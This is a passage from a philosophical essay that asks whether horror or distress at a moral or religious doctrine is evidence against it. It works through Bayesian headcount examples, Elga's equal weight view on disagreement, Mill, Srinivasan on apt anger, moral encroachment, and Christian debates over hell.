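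Beckstead's argument does not explain why the true moral theory should be simple. Anyone who expects it to be is relying on a hunch, which may be noisy too. Simple doctrines have also been wrong. An SS man who dismissed his nausea beside a mass grave as an outlier, and took Himmler's doctrine as the line of best fit, would have been loosely following the method. His mistake would have been to treat his reaction to people dying in front of him as unreliable. How noisy intuitions are depends on the subject. People have good reason to distrust their impressions of trillions of imaginary lives, but much less reason to distrust their horror at suffering they can see.

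### Re-examining a premise or giving way

A person who is revolted by a conclusion should always recheck the premises, because her revulsion may reveal a case she had not thought of when she accepted them. Suppose an official tells Ruth that a state may do whatever saves the most lives, that imprisoning deserters' parents would save the most lives, and that the state may therefore imprison them. The first premise sounded reasonable while she was thinking of hospitals and flood defences. Once she thinks of the parents, it no longer seems true, because it lets the state punish people who have done nothing wrong. She began with a Moorean reply, that the conclusion is so clearly false that some premise must be false too. She now has an objection to the first premise, which she can put to someone who does not share her horror.

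She may go back and find every premise as plausible as before. She should then keep rejecting the conclusion, with less confidence, if the argument is long, its premises are only probable, or the speaker is clever enough to have argued equally well for the opposite. She should move towards accepting it if the premises are few and nearly certain, she can explain her revulsion by something irrelevant, such as an inability to picture large numbers, and the revulsion weakens when she imagines the case more accurately.

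Believing a conclusion is also different from acting on it. The Repugnant Conclusion has very few practical implications. Huemer, who accepts it, points out that a world crowded enough to make everyone's life barely worth living would probably contain less total well-being than a less crowded one, so even he has no reason to aim for it. An argument for infanticide could affect what someone does, but a parent who came to think it 60% likely that killing a disabled baby was permissible would still be taking a 40% risk of doing something close to murder by acting on that belief.

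## What other people's distress shows about a belief

A person may accept a doctrine after weighing the arguments, then find that her belief horrifies somebody else. She did not know this when she weighed the arguments, so she may wonder whether it should change her mind. People can be sincerely distressed by both true and false beliefs, so it is a mistake to argue, as some people would, that no true belief could hurt others so much. It is also a mistake to take the reaction as a hint that she is right, as others would, reasoning roughly as Graham did about anger.

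### Ann and Beth

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who stand at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Suppose Ann believes that abortion in early pregnancy is morally permissible, Beth believes that it is not, and both are sincere. Ann is distressed that a friend could think a woman must go through pregnancy and childbirth against her will, and Beth is distressed that a friend could think a woman may have a defenceless human being killed.

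Let p be the claim that abortion in early pregnancy is permissible.

1. Ann believes p, and this distresses Beth.
2. Beth believes not-p, and this distresses Ann.
3. Either p is true or not-p is true.
4. If p is true, a true belief distresses Beth.
5. If not-p is true, a true belief distresses Ann.
6. Therefore, a true belief distresses at least one of them.

By the same reasoning, the other woman is distressed by a false belief. We can know this without settling the question of abortion, and the reasoning applies to each woman's own distress.

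The proof works only if the two beliefs contradict each other. "Abortion is always permissible" and "abortion is never permissible" could both be false, since the answer might depend on the circumstances, and then two people who held them would both be distressed by false beliefs. Relativists, who think that moral claims are true only relative to a culture, might say that Ann and Beth are both right, each by the standards of the group that raised her, so true beliefs distress them both. G. E. Moore's objection to such views, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that people like Ann and Beth would then be talking about different things and would not be disagreeing.

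The proof rules out the inference "this belief sincerely distresses her, so it is false", but distress could still be evidence. If false beliefs distress people somewhat more often than true ones, as Kass would expect, each report of distress would count a little against the belief.

### What sincerity adds

Suppose that a doctrine would revolt 60% of people if it were false and 50% if it were true. One person's revulsion is then 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2 times, as likely if the doctrine is false. (This is the Bayes factor in favour of the doctrine's falsity, so numbers above 1 count against the doctrine.)

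Now suppose that half of the people who feel no revulsion pretend to feel it because their friends expect it. Then 80% of people will say the doctrine revolts them if it is false, and 75% will if it is true, so a person's saying so favors falsehood by a factor of only about 1.07. If you learn that the person is sincere, the factor returns to 1.2, but no higher, because sincerity guarantees only that the feeling is there.

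People sometimes perform distress, so it can be worth asking whether a display is genuine. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, suggests that fairly prosperous people often perform anger on behalf of those whom politicians have neglected. But a sincere person can still be mistaken, even for good reasons. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, considers a woman who is angry at a friend for missing her party. The woman reasonably but wrongly believes that the friend did wrong. Srinivasan would excuse the anger but says that it is not apt, her word for fitting. If the woman learned that her friend had never promised to come, she would hardly insist that her anger had been fitting.

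Some supporters of legal abortion say that its opponents really want to control women, and some opponents say that its supporters really care about convenience. Even if all these accusations of bad faith were false, abortion would be no more or less permissible. Each side can therefore admit that the other's distress is genuine without conceding anything about abortion.

### Moral conviction and the sense of fact

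Ann and Beth may both see sincere moral distress as more than a feeling, because people tend to experience their moral convictions as facts. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research. Psychologists in this field ask people how far their feelings about an issue reflect their core moral beliefs, typically on a five-point scale, rather than deciding in advance which issues are moral. One person may see abortion as a question of fundamental right and wrong, while another only prefers that it be available.

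Across three studies covering 21 issues, including abortion, capital punishment and gun control, people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to regard their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid for everyone everywhere (0.44). The link remained after the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength. *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* reports that people see beliefs that bad acts are wrong as especially objective, and these are the beliefs most likely to come with horror.

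None of the studies measured whether the convictions were true, and people hold strong convictions on opposing sides. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the power of states to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. Among people with strong moral convictions about assisted suicide, opponents thought the decision unfair and supporters thought it fair, regardless of how legitimate they had considered the court beforehand. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, writes that confidence alone is not really evidence of knowledge, "especially when others have equal confidence in opposing views".

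Feeling and conviction also strengthen each other. In one study that followed people through an American election campaign, those with stronger moral convictions about the candidates early on felt more enthusiasm and hostility later. In other studies, people who had strong emotions about an issue came to hold their view with more moral conviction, and emotion predicted this better than beliefs about harm did. Suppose Beth's distress at Ann's view makes Beth surer that abortion is wrong, and being surer makes her more distressed. Her certainty and distress can then both grow without her learning anything new about abortion. The same can happen to Ann.

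### Mill on opinion and offence

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which asks how far society may control what individuals do, the philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone else who is offended at his holding it. He compares them to an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. Mill is answering the religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, retorts that they disregard his by persisting in their abominable worship.

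Mill's comparison of an opinion to a purse explains who is entitled to decide what a person believes. It doesn't show that the belief is true, since a purse belongs to its owner whatever it contains. If Mill is right, neither Ann nor Beth gains authority over the other's opinion by being distressed by it, but if their opinions contradict each other, at least one is still false.

Mill also says that most Spaniards thought it a gross impiety to worship God in any way but the Catholic one, and that people throughout southern Europe found married clergy indecent and disgusting. He asks his Protestant readers what they think of these "perfectly sincere feelings" and of attempts to enforce them on non-Catholics. Anyone who objects to such enforcement but wants to suppress practices she finds scandalous has to adopt what he calls the logic of persecutors, that we may persecute others because we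 are right, and they may not persecute us because they are wrong.

His argument is about coercion, but people can make a similar mistake about evidence. If Catholics' distress doesn't show a Protestant that Protestant worship is false, she can't consistently cite Protestants' distress to show that Catholic worship is false. She may think that Protestants are better judges, but she needs a reason for thinking so other than their distress.

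Mill thinks a majority's opinion is more reliable on some questions than on others. On duties to others, he thinks the majority is often wrong but more often right, because people only have to judge how some kind of conduct would affect their own interests. On conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it, he thinks the majority is as likely to be wrong as right, because its members are judging what is good for other people or merely consulting their own tastes. This distinction does not settle how reliable a majority's opinion on abortion is, because Beth counts the fetus among the others whose interests are at stake and Ann, on at least some versions of her view, does not.

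### A hundred people

If one person's distress is weak evidence, the distress of many people could still be strong evidence. Suppose that 100 people hear the doctrine that would revolt each of them with a probability of 0.6 if it were false and 0.5 if it were true. Each person who is revolted contributes a factor of 1.2 in favour of falsity. Each person who stays calm contributes 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. If everyone reacts independently, the factors multiply, so when r people are revolted:

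factor = 1.2^r × 0.8^(100 − r)

| Reactions | Factor in favour of falsity | Confidence that the doctrine is false, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One person revolted, nobody else asked | 1.2 | 55% |
| 70 of 100 revolted | about 430 | 99.8% |
| 60 of 100 revolted | 7.5 | 88% |
| 55 of 100 revolted | 0.99 | 50% |
| 51 of 100 revolted | 0.19 | 16% |
| 70 people revolted, all copying one source, nobody else asked | 1.2 | 55% |

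If we expect about 60 people in 100 to be revolted if a doctrine is false and about 50 if it is true, then 70 independent reports of revulsion are very strong evidence against the doctrine, even though each report is weak evidence alone. Fifty-five reports are almost no evidence, although they are a majority, because 55 is halfway between the two expected numbers. Fifty-one reports favour the doctrine by about five to one. So knowing that most people find a doctrine revolting doesn't tell us which way the evidence points unless we also know how many people to expect in each case.

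The figure of 430 also depends heavily on the two probabilities. If people are slightly easier to revolt, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the same 70 reports give a factor of only about 9. At 0.8 and 0.7, they favour the doctrine by about 17 to one. Arguing from a headcount therefore requires knowing these probabilities to within a few percentage points, and nobody knows them that precisely for real doctrines.

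The reports must also be independent. If all 70 people took their revulsion from the same newspaper columnist, and would have shared whatever the columnist felt, only one person has reacted to the doctrine and the factor is 1.2. If the other 30 people thought for themselves and stayed calm, the evidence is one revolted person and 30 calm ones, which favours the doctrine by more than 600 to one.

It is hard to know how independent people's moral reactions are. Skitka and colleagues report that people with strong moral convictions resist pressure to agree with a majority, even when they have to dissent in public. This suggests that many of them aren't copying the people around them. But they may all have acquired the conviction years earlier from the same church, school or party, in which case their reactions still aren't independent.

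People who count how many others are distressed by a doctrine also tend to hear only from those who are. In a city of a million people, anyone could collect 70 signatures against the doctrine whether it was true or false, so a petition with 70 names is almost no evidence either way (its Bayes factor is almost exactly 1). Asking 100 people chosen at random and reporting how many refused to sign would be far more informative.

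### Disagreement between equals

This calculation uses each person's beliefs as a slightly unreliable indicator of the facts. Roger White calls this treating people as thermometers in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), and asks whether a person should treat herself the same way. If Ann's thermometer reads 18 degrees and Beth's reads 21, and neither has reason to think hers is the better instrument, it would be silly of Ann to trust 18 because the thermometer is hers. If Ann's moral reactions are like this, it seems that she can't trust them over Beth's unless she already has a reason to think herself the better judge. White offers some considerations from probability theory that suggest the situation may be less bad than it seems.

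Elga defends the equal weight view. It holds that if you think, before considering a question, that you and a friend are equally likely to be right about it should you disagree, you should still think so when you do disagree. He imagines two friends who watch a series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you were one of them, and were 70% sure that you were right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would think your friend had made about 70 of the mistakes. You would conclude that you were a much better judge without checking any results, which Elga thinks is absurd.

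He considers two rival views. On the first, you may give your own judgement extra weight because it is yours, which the horse races seem to rule out. On the second, whoever has in fact judged the evidence correctly may keep her opinion, but that would be little help to Ann and Beth, since each thinks she has done so.

Horror at a doctrine resembles a reaction in a case that Elga discusses. Two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 and the other $280. The first finds $280 insane and may reasonably favour her own answer, since before doing the sum she would have expected an answer that struck her as insane to be wrong. But suppose she learns that her friend finds $28 just as insane, and that in past disputes of this kind each has been wrong about half the time. She should then think they are equally likely to be right.

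Beth's distress can cancel the evidence from Ann's. Suppose Ann thinks abortion is permissible and Beth thinks it isn't. Each is revolted by 80% of false doctrines and 40% of true ones, and their reactions are independent. Ann's revulsion at Beth's view doubles the odds that abortion is permissible, and Beth's revulsion at Ann's view halves them, back to where they started. So Beth's distress may remove the support that Ann thought her own distress gave her, even if it doesn't show that Ann is wrong.

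The equal weight view requires Ann to suspend judgement about abortion only if she considers Beth as good a judge as herself, and Elga thinks that she will not. Ann and Beth have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion. Elga argues that if Ann set all these questions aside, she would have no definite opinion of Beth's moral judgement left, and so would still not consider her an equally good judge.

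Beth can reason in the same way about Ann. Elga's argument explains how two thoughtful people can each remain confident without treating their own opinion as special, but one of them is still wrong. His answer also depends on how far the disagreement extends. If Ann and Beth agreed on most moral questions and differed only on abortion and a few closely related ones, Ann would probably regard Beth as nearly her equal, and should then give real weight to Beth's view. Elga thinks most people defer to others much less than they should.

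In "Reflection and Disagreement", Adam Elga accepts that if 99 of a person's equals have considered a question independently and agree, their judgement should far outweigh the person's own, as it would if 99 people got the same answer to a sum. But on a subject like abortion, Ann, a person in his example, picks out her equals partly by whether they agree with her on related questions. Their agreement with her about abortion is therefore partly a result of how she chose them, and it should impress her much less than the agreement of 99 people chosen for their skill at arithmetic.

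Some philosophers doubt that anyone can treat her own reasoning entirely as an instrument. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this approach can't make sense of a person who is reasonably unsure what rationality itself requires. The difficulty arises when Ann tries to step back from her own reasoning, but she can still ask how reliable a hundred strangers are.

### The distress of people whom a doctrine concerns

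The strongest argument for counting distress as evidence is that some people know things about a doctrine that others don't, because they have lived with its effects.

Take the doctrine that it is kinder never to tell adopted people who their birth parents were, because not knowing spares them pain. Suppose the doctrine would distress 70% of adopted adults if not knowing usually caused pain, and 20% if it usually spared them pain. An adopted adult's distress is then 3.5 times as likely if the doctrine is false as if it is true. For a stranger's distress, the ratio might be 1.2, because the stranger can only imagine what the adopted adult has experienced. Her distress may be the first sign others notice of what not knowing was like, but once she describes it, her description is much better evidence.

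Several feminist philosophers have argued that such distress reveals things that other people miss. Srinivasan traces the idea to the writer Audre Lorde, who saw women's anger at racism as a possible source of "clarification", and names Marilyn Frye, Uma Narayan and Alison Jaggar among those who developed it. Jaggar calls feelings that clash with a society's prevailing values "outlaw emotions". For example, a woman may feel afraid or uncomfortable at sexual banter that everyone around her calls flattering. If she is alone, she may doubt her sanity, but if other women tell her they feel the same, they can begin to ask whether "flattering" is the right description. Jaggar thinks the feelings of subordinated people are more likely to be appropriate than those of the people above them, but she does not think anyone should trust such feelings without question, since they may be self-deceptive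 or products of oppressive values.

The banter example supports her well because the doctrine is partly about how women feel. "Women enjoy this" is a factual claim, and a woman who is frightened by the banter is direct evidence against it. A woman's fear bears less directly on doctrines about other matters.

Srinivasan asks whether anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it does the angry person no good. She begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, where the writer James Baldwin argued that black Americans had built the country's wealth for nothing, under someone else's whip. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, did not dispute the history but warned that white people would meet black anger with violence. That warning bears on whether anger is useful, which is a separate question from whether it fits the facts. Baldwin called the facts a matter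 of historical record, so people who distrusted his anger could check them there.

She also criticises people who dismiss a woman's anger as shrill, or a black man's as thuggish. They look for a cause of the anger and ignore the possibility that there is a good reason for it. Explaining distress away like this is a debunking argument, and it needs evidence like any other argument. People on both sides of the abortion debate are tempted to apply such arguments only to their opponents.

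But we can't use the aptness of anger at a doctrine to show that the doctrine is wrong. For Srinivasan, anger is apt only if there has been a genuine moral violation and the angry person knows of it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. So, as with Ruth's horror at executions, we have to establish the violation first. Bertram, who finds Srinivasan's argument persuasive, also concludes that we need an independent theory of morality to determine when anger is appropriate. He points out that people get angry whenever they are denied what they think they are entitled to, and that they are often not entitled to it.

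Distress can also be good evidence that something is wrong but poor evidence of what it is. In *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law 2025), an interview about her paper, Srinivasan discusses the anger of some of Donald Trump's voters. She thinks that part of it responds to real economic insecurity, but that these voters wrongly blame migrants and minorities for it. The voters' opponents would dispute parts of her diagnosis, and many of the voters would dispute all of it. But this kind of mistake is clearly possible. A patient having a heart attack may feel the pain in an arm, and a doctor should take that pain seriously without treating the arm as its source.

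The people a doctrine concerns may also have special reasons to misjudge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither a prisoner facing execution nor someone with strong feelings of vengeance may be able to take an objective view of capital punishment. Slave-owners were among the people most affected by the doctrine that slavery is wrong, and many would have been distressed by it whether or not it was true, because they stood to lose a great deal. So we should ask whether a person's position gave her information about the question in dispute. Martin, whose sister was murdered, knows better than Ruth does what a murder does to a family. That is relevant to how much a murderer deserves to suffer, but it doesn't make Martin an authority on whether a state may kill the murderer.

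People with relevant experience have testified on both sides of the abortion debate. A woman who was refused an abortion can describe how the pregnancy and its aftermath harmed her, and a woman who regrets having had one can describe how that harmed her. Both are good evidence against anyone who claims that such harms are rare or trivial, and a fair-minded person would want to know how many women there are of each kind. Neither woman's distress settles whether a fetus has a right to life. If it does, as Beth believes, those with most at stake can never testify, and any count of the distress of those affected will leave them out. If Ann is right that an early fetus has no such right, the count leaves no one out. We therefore cannot decide whether the evidence is incomplete without first answering part of the question it was supposed to help answer.

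### Harm done by saying it

Someone who says "it hurts me when you say that" is usually the best authority on whether it does. Her distress is itself a harm, so it is very strong evidence that the statement is harmful, but it may be no evidence that the statement is false. Someone who tells a violent husband where his wife is hiding may do terrible harm by telling the truth, while a false compliment may do none.

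People can easily confuse the harm done by voicing a belief with evidence against it, because harm does give them reasons to act differently. If Ann's remarks defending abortion hurt Beth, Ann may have good reason to choose her words more carefully, wait for a better moment, or say nothing. But these are reasons about speaking, and they don't make it any more likely that abortion is wrong. Ann could act on any of them without changing her mind.

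Srinivasan describes a similar confusion in an unfaithful lover who says his partner shouldn't be angry because her anger will only make him cheat more. He may be right about the effects of her anger, but that does not show whether she has cause for it. People change the subject in the same way when they are asked whether their doctrine is true and reply that denying it would hurt others, or when they are told that their words are cruel and reply that the words are true.

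Harm bears on a doctrine's truth when the doctrine makes claims about harm. "Nobody suffers from being told this" is false if somebody does, and "people should say this openly, because it helps those who hear it" loses its support if those who hear it say it makes them miserable. Most doctrines about abortion make no such claim. Saying that abortion kills a child may wound a woman who has had an abortion, and saying that an early fetus is only a cluster of cells may wound a woman who is grieving for a miscarriage. Both women deserve tact, whatever the truth about abortion is.

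## Revulsion at factual claims, and the dispute over hell

When Ruth recoils from the doctrine that a state may execute murderers, her feeling and the doctrine are both about whether such executions are right. But a factual claim can be both appalling and true. Horror at the deaths in the fourteenth-century plague is no evidence that they did not happen, because the plague's spread did not depend on whether they were bad.

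### Linking premises

Horror can still bear on a factual claim through a linking premise, and the premise need not be about God. Suppose a neighbour tells Ruth that her brother beats his wife. Ruth's horror gives her some reason to doubt the story, because she knows her brother well and has rarely known him to do anything that horrified her. If the neighbour had accused a stranger, Ruth might have been just as horrified, but her horror would not have been evidence about what he had done.

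The inference is only as reliable as its premise. In 1943 Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish resistance, told the US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter how the Germans were murdering the Jews of Poland. Frankfurter answered that he was unable to believe him, though he did not think Karski was lying. He presumably assumed, as many people wrongly did, that human beings would not do such things on such a scale.

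Inferring "this is not so" from "this would be appalling" without a linking premise is a fallacy. The microbiologist Bernard Davis named it the moralistic fallacy in *Nature* in 1978, when some people wanted to stop research whose results might be morally dangerous. He saw it as the reverse of the better-known mistake of concluding that something is right because it is natural. D'Arms and Jacobson use the same name for a different error, about whether an emotion is accurate.

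### Letting morality decide the facts

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues (2000) studied how people respond to what they called forbidden base rates. A base rate is how common something is in a group, such as the rate of house fires in a neighbourhood. In their scenario, an insurance executive prices cover for neighbourhoods with different fire risks. When the high-risk neighbourhoods were mostly black, the participants who cared most about racial equality were the least willing to use the figures and the angriest at anyone who did. Some of these participants used the figures before learning about the racial pattern, and then tried to show that they were fair-minded.

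These participants need not have committed Davis's fallacy. Someone can accept that fires are more common in a neighbourhood and still think it unfair to charge its residents more, since the residents may already be suffering from past discrimination. That person would commit the fallacy only by concluding from the unfairness that fires were not more common there.

Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo (2021) asked more directly what people think others should believe. They used everyday dilemmas in which the evidence favoured one belief and a moral obligation favoured another, such as when evidence suggests that a friend has committed a crime. Across three studies, participants often thought the moral consideration was a legitimate reason to believe something the evidence did not support. They required less evidence for morally good beliefs than for morally risky ones. Sometimes they also treated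 a belief's moral goodness as a justification in its own right, and recommended the belief even though they thought the evidence for it was poor.

The results concern what people approve of, and people may approve of bad reasoning. The case of the friend is also easy to misread, because a friend usually knows something about the accused. If Martin has known a man for twenty years and never seen him steal, that is ordinary evidence of the man's innocence, and Martin can use it without appealing to friendship. Loyalty adds no further evidence, because a thief's friends are as obliged to be loyal as an honest man's.

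### Demanding more evidence

Some philosophers defend part of what Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants did. Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about, and that people need more evidence before they may hold a belief that might do so. Sarah Moss and Mark Schroeder defend related views. Philosophers call this moral encroachment, because moral considerations affect whether someone may hold a belief, which seemed to depend on evidence alone.

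A standard example involves the black historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, on the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he was hosting a dinner at a club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat-check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Suppose she was 90% sure that he was an attendant, given how many of the black men in the building worked there, and that she would normally believe anything she was 85% sure of. Basu could say that the risk of wronging him raises that threshold to, for example, 95%, so she should not have believed that he was an attendant.

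Raising the bar for belief leaves the probability that Franklin worked there at 90%. The woman's evidence still makes it only 10% likely that he was a guest, so a higher bar can at most require her to suspend judgement. Further evidence can change the probability. Franklin recalled that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he did not. If the woman had taken this into account, she would have had almost no reason to think he worked there. Georgi Gardiner and other critics of moral encroachment think that other people who form racist beliefs have usually handled their evidence badly too, so criticising them does not require a special moral standard.

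If Basu is right, the horror of an accusation or a doctrine can justify someone in demanding very good evidence before believing it, but not in concluding that it is false. The stakes may also favour believing a doctrine. Jensen (1993) remarks in *Intolerable But Moral?* that people who believe in hell are merely foolish if it does not exist, but people who do not believe in it may be in great danger if it does. That danger may be a reason to look into the question, but it does not make hell any more likely to exist.

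### The argument from God's goodness

Religious believers sometimes accuse one another of Davis's fallacy. In June 2026 the Catholic writer Thomas Mirus accused another Catholic, George Weigel, of it in Catholic Culture's *Weigel’s “argument” against hell*. Weigel had criticised the Society of Saint Pius X, a traditionalist group, for teaching that everyone must belong to the Catholic Church to be saved. He warned readers that, on its teaching, their Lutheran, Jewish and unbelieving friends would go to hell. Mirus replied that a doctrine isn't false just because people find it unpleasant to imagine their families in hell.

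Mirus is right about that, but the passage he quotes contains more than an appeal to emotion. Weigel also says that the church excommunicated a priest, Leonard Feeney, in 1953 for this extreme position. This is an argument from authority, and Mirus answers it by saying that the church disciplined Feeney for a different error. Even the part about the reader's friends could become an argument if Weigel added a premise about God:

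1. If anyone suffers forever after death, God allows it.
2. God is good.
3. A good God would not allow it.
4. So nobody suffers forever after death.

This argument is valid, and horror legitimately supports its third line, the linking premise. How much the horror affects the conclusion depends on how sure a person is of the second line. Suppose, using invented figures, that Ruth is at first 50% sure that letting some people suffer forever would be just, and that her revulsion lowers this to 33%. She thinks a good God would never let them suffer forever if it were unjust, and would be 60% likely to do so if it were just. She thinks a power that did not care about justice would be 30% likely to do so in either case.

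| Who Ruth thinks decides what happens after death | Confidence that some people suffer forever, before revulsion | After revulsion |
|---|---|---|
| A good God | 30% | 20% |
| A good God or an indifferent power, equally likely | 30% | 25% |
| An indifferent power | 30% | 30% |

In the bottom row her horror is as strong as in the top row, but she has nothing to connect it to the facts.

Christians who accept the second line disagree about what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* sorts them using three propositions that cannot all be true: that God aims to win over every person, that God succeeds with everyone he aims to win over, and that some people remain separated from God forever.

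| Group | Proposition it rejects | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Augustinians, after Augustine of Hippo | God aims to win over everyone | God chooses some people, the elect, and passes over the rest |
| Arminians, after Jacobus Arminius | God always succeeds | Some people freely refuse him |
| Universalists | Some people remain separated forever | God wins everyone over in the end |

Arminians call the Augustinian God unfair because he saves some people and refuses to save others who are no worse. Augustinians answer that if the saved differ from the damned by choosing better, the saved have something to boast about, whereas the New Testament says that salvation is a gift. The Augustinian view is the most vulnerable to objections based on horror, because on that view God could save everyone and does not.

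### Channing's attack on Calvinism

John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, taught a version of the Augustinian view, and many American churches followed him. In *Unitarian Christianity*, a sermon he preached in Baltimore in 1819, the Unitarian minister William Ellery Channing attacked this view from the premise that God is good "in the proper sense of these words". He complained that Christians tend to treat God as too great to be subject to morality. He said people can speak magnificently of a being while describing him as acting odiously, as the pagans did when they called Jupiter the best of gods and told stories of his cruelty.

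Channing then described his opponents' teaching that God brings children into life with a nature wholly averse to good. In their view, God rescues some of them by a special influence and commands the rest to repent without giving them the help they would need, then punishes them more severely for refusing. Channing said that offers of forgiveness on these terms filled him with horror. But he had already given his reason for objecting: a nature that unfailingly inclined a child to evil would free the child from guilt, so endless punishment for it would be monstrously unjust. Someone who felt no horror could still follow this argument and look for a flaw in it.

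He objected to something narrower than hell itself. He believed that God's mercy reaches the guilty only through repentance, and he expected a "fearful retribution" for those who refused to repent. His horror would not have supported a universalist who thought that nobody would face any retribution.

Calvinists replied that God is infinitely wiser than people, who should submit their corrupted reason to his word. Channing thought this reply was self-defeating, because people rely on reason to conclude that God exists, that he tells the truth and that the Bible comes from him. If reason is too corrupted to judge whether God's conduct is just, it is also too corrupted to establish any of this, and the reply undermines Christianity as well as the objection to Calvinism. Channing admitted that passions mislead people when they read the Bible. He said that ambitious people find doctrines there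 that favour their power and that timid and dejected people find a gloomy system, though a Calvinist could add that comfortable people find a kindly one.

### Whether "good" means the same thing of God

In 1858 the Oxford theologian Henry Mansel defended a more sophisticated version of the reply Channing had attacked. In lectures on the limits of religious thought, he argued that people cannot know God's nature as it is in itself, and so cannot measure divine goodness by human goodness. He thought that earthly suffering and the success of the wicked are compatible with God's goodness, but that people cannot explain them by supposing that God is good in the same way a man is.

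John Stuart Mill answered him in 1865 in his examination of William Hamilton's philosophy, now Volume IX of *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill*. Mill argued that God's goodness might be far greater than ours but must be the same in kind, or people should not call it goodness. He refused to call any being good who was not what he meant when he called a fellow human being good. If such a being could sentence him to hell for refusing, he wrote, "to hell I will go".

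This often-quoted defiance does not show that there is no hell. Mill grants for the sake of argument that a powerful being might send him there, and refuses only to praise it. His point about trust is stronger. Anyone who accepts a revelation has to assume that God would not deceive people, and that is an assumption about God's goodness in the ordinary sense. If divine goodness might include what would be cruelty in a man, it might also include what would be lying, and Mansel would then have no reason to believe what God had revealed about hell or anything else.

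Mansel defended himself in *The Philosophy of the Conditioned*. An easier answer to Mill for a believer is to accept that "good" means the same thing when applied to God as to people, and to say that God knows more. A small child may think a surgeon cruel in the ordinary sense of the word. On this answer, a person horrified by the doctrine understands goodness but does not know what a good being in God's position would have reason to do.

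### Believers who felt the horror

Some of the best-known defenders of damnation were horrified by it. Calvin asked why Adam's fall had condemned whole peoples, including their infant children, to eternal death, and answered that God had willed it. He admitted that this decree was *horribile*, which translators render as "horrible" or "dreadful". But he thought that the Bible taught it, and that nobody could deny that God had foreseen the outcome when he created human beings.

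C. S. Lewis wrote in *The Problem of Pain* (1940) that he would remove the doctrine of hell from Christianity more willingly than any other if he could. He tried to show that hell was moral, though not that it was tolerable. He relied on the words of Jesus, the church's constant teaching, and an argument that the damned choose their own condition and lock the doors of hell from the inside. Since he gave his reasons, readers can weigh them without counting his reluctance as evidence.

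In a 1963 letter about the massacres that God commands in the book of Joshua, Lewis wrote that if God's goodness and the Bible's freedom from error conflicted, God's goodness was the more certain of the two. He accepted the doctrine of hell, then, because he thought it was consistent with God's goodness, and he would have had to reconsider it if he had come to think otherwise.

Jonathan Edwards once had the same feeling. He recalled that he had objected since childhood to the doctrine that God chooses some people for eternal life and leaves others to everlasting torment. He then became fully satisfied that it was just, and though he remembered the time well, he could not explain how he had been convinced. Later the doctrine often seemed to him "exceeding pleasant, bright, and sweet".

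The doctrine had not changed, so its truth cannot explain why Edwards felt horror at one time and delight at another. His delight may have been the better response. He said that his reason now grasped the justice of what God does, and better understanding can remove a mistaken feeling, as learning what injections do can ease a fear of them. But Edwards could not name anything he had learned. He came from a family of ministers and wanted to be a faithful Christian, so his horror was painful to him and might have faded whether or not the doctrine was true.

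A Calvinist may answer that God's grace had opened Edwards's heart. If grace brings delight in true doctrines and never in false ones, his delight is excellent evidence. But Edwards could use that evidence only if he knew that grace had caused his delight, and his belief in that kind of grace was part of the same system of theology. A Calvinist who also attributes other people's horror to their lack of grace repeats the mistake of the preacher who blamed calm on a dulled conscience.

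Jensen also finds the possibility of hell intolerable, but he thinks this is because it is intolerable that human beings should act as wickedly as they do. He was replying to the universalist Thomas Talbott, who had written that he could not be happy if his daughter were damned. Jensen imagines that his own son has deliberately made himself wicked and asks which son he would want to see happy, the one who used to exist or the one who exists now. Talbott could naturally reply that he would want his child changed and then happy, and Jensen's case does not show why God could not change the son.

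Jensen's better argument concerns the source of the linking premise. He doubts that reason or experience could establish that God loves everyone, given how much people suffer, so only the Bible could justify believing it. But according to the same Bible, God hates wrongdoers and unbelievers will perish. A reader who accepts the Bible's claims about God's love but rejects its claims about God's wrath is trusting the same source only when its claims are pleasant. Mill's point about trust applies here too, because a reader needs some confidence in God's goodness before she has reason to believe the Bible at all.

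### Rooney and the fault of the damned

David Lewis argued that a God who set up the world so that people could end up in eternal torment would be to blame for it, and Laura Ekstrom turned this into an argument that God does not exist. Her argument relies on the premise that ending up in hell cannot be a person's own fault, since a good God might allow people to suffer forever if it were. Talbott's dilemma supports that premise. Someone who fully understood what God is and what separation from him means would be too irrational to be free if she chose separation, while someone who did not understand would be rejecting only a caricature of God.

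Rooney (2024) argues in *Hell?* that people can reject God without understanding what they are rejecting. A man who chooses water has chosen not to drink milk, even if he never thought of milk. Similarly, on what Rooney calls the classical Christian view, someone who commits a serious sin prefers a lesser good to God and so turns away from God, whatever their intention. Ignorance does not always excuse wrongdoing, either. Men who commit sexual assault are seldom fully aware of what they do to their victims, and their failure to care about it is much of what makes them guilty.

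This answers the second half of the dilemma well with respect to guilt, but it is less convincing about the size of the penalty. The assailant in Rooney's example is guilty of something dreadful, but a person can be guilty of a wrong without being responsible for every consequence somebody attaches to it. If a state secretly made shoplifting a capital offence, a shoplifter would still be guilty of theft, but it would be strange to say she had chosen to die.

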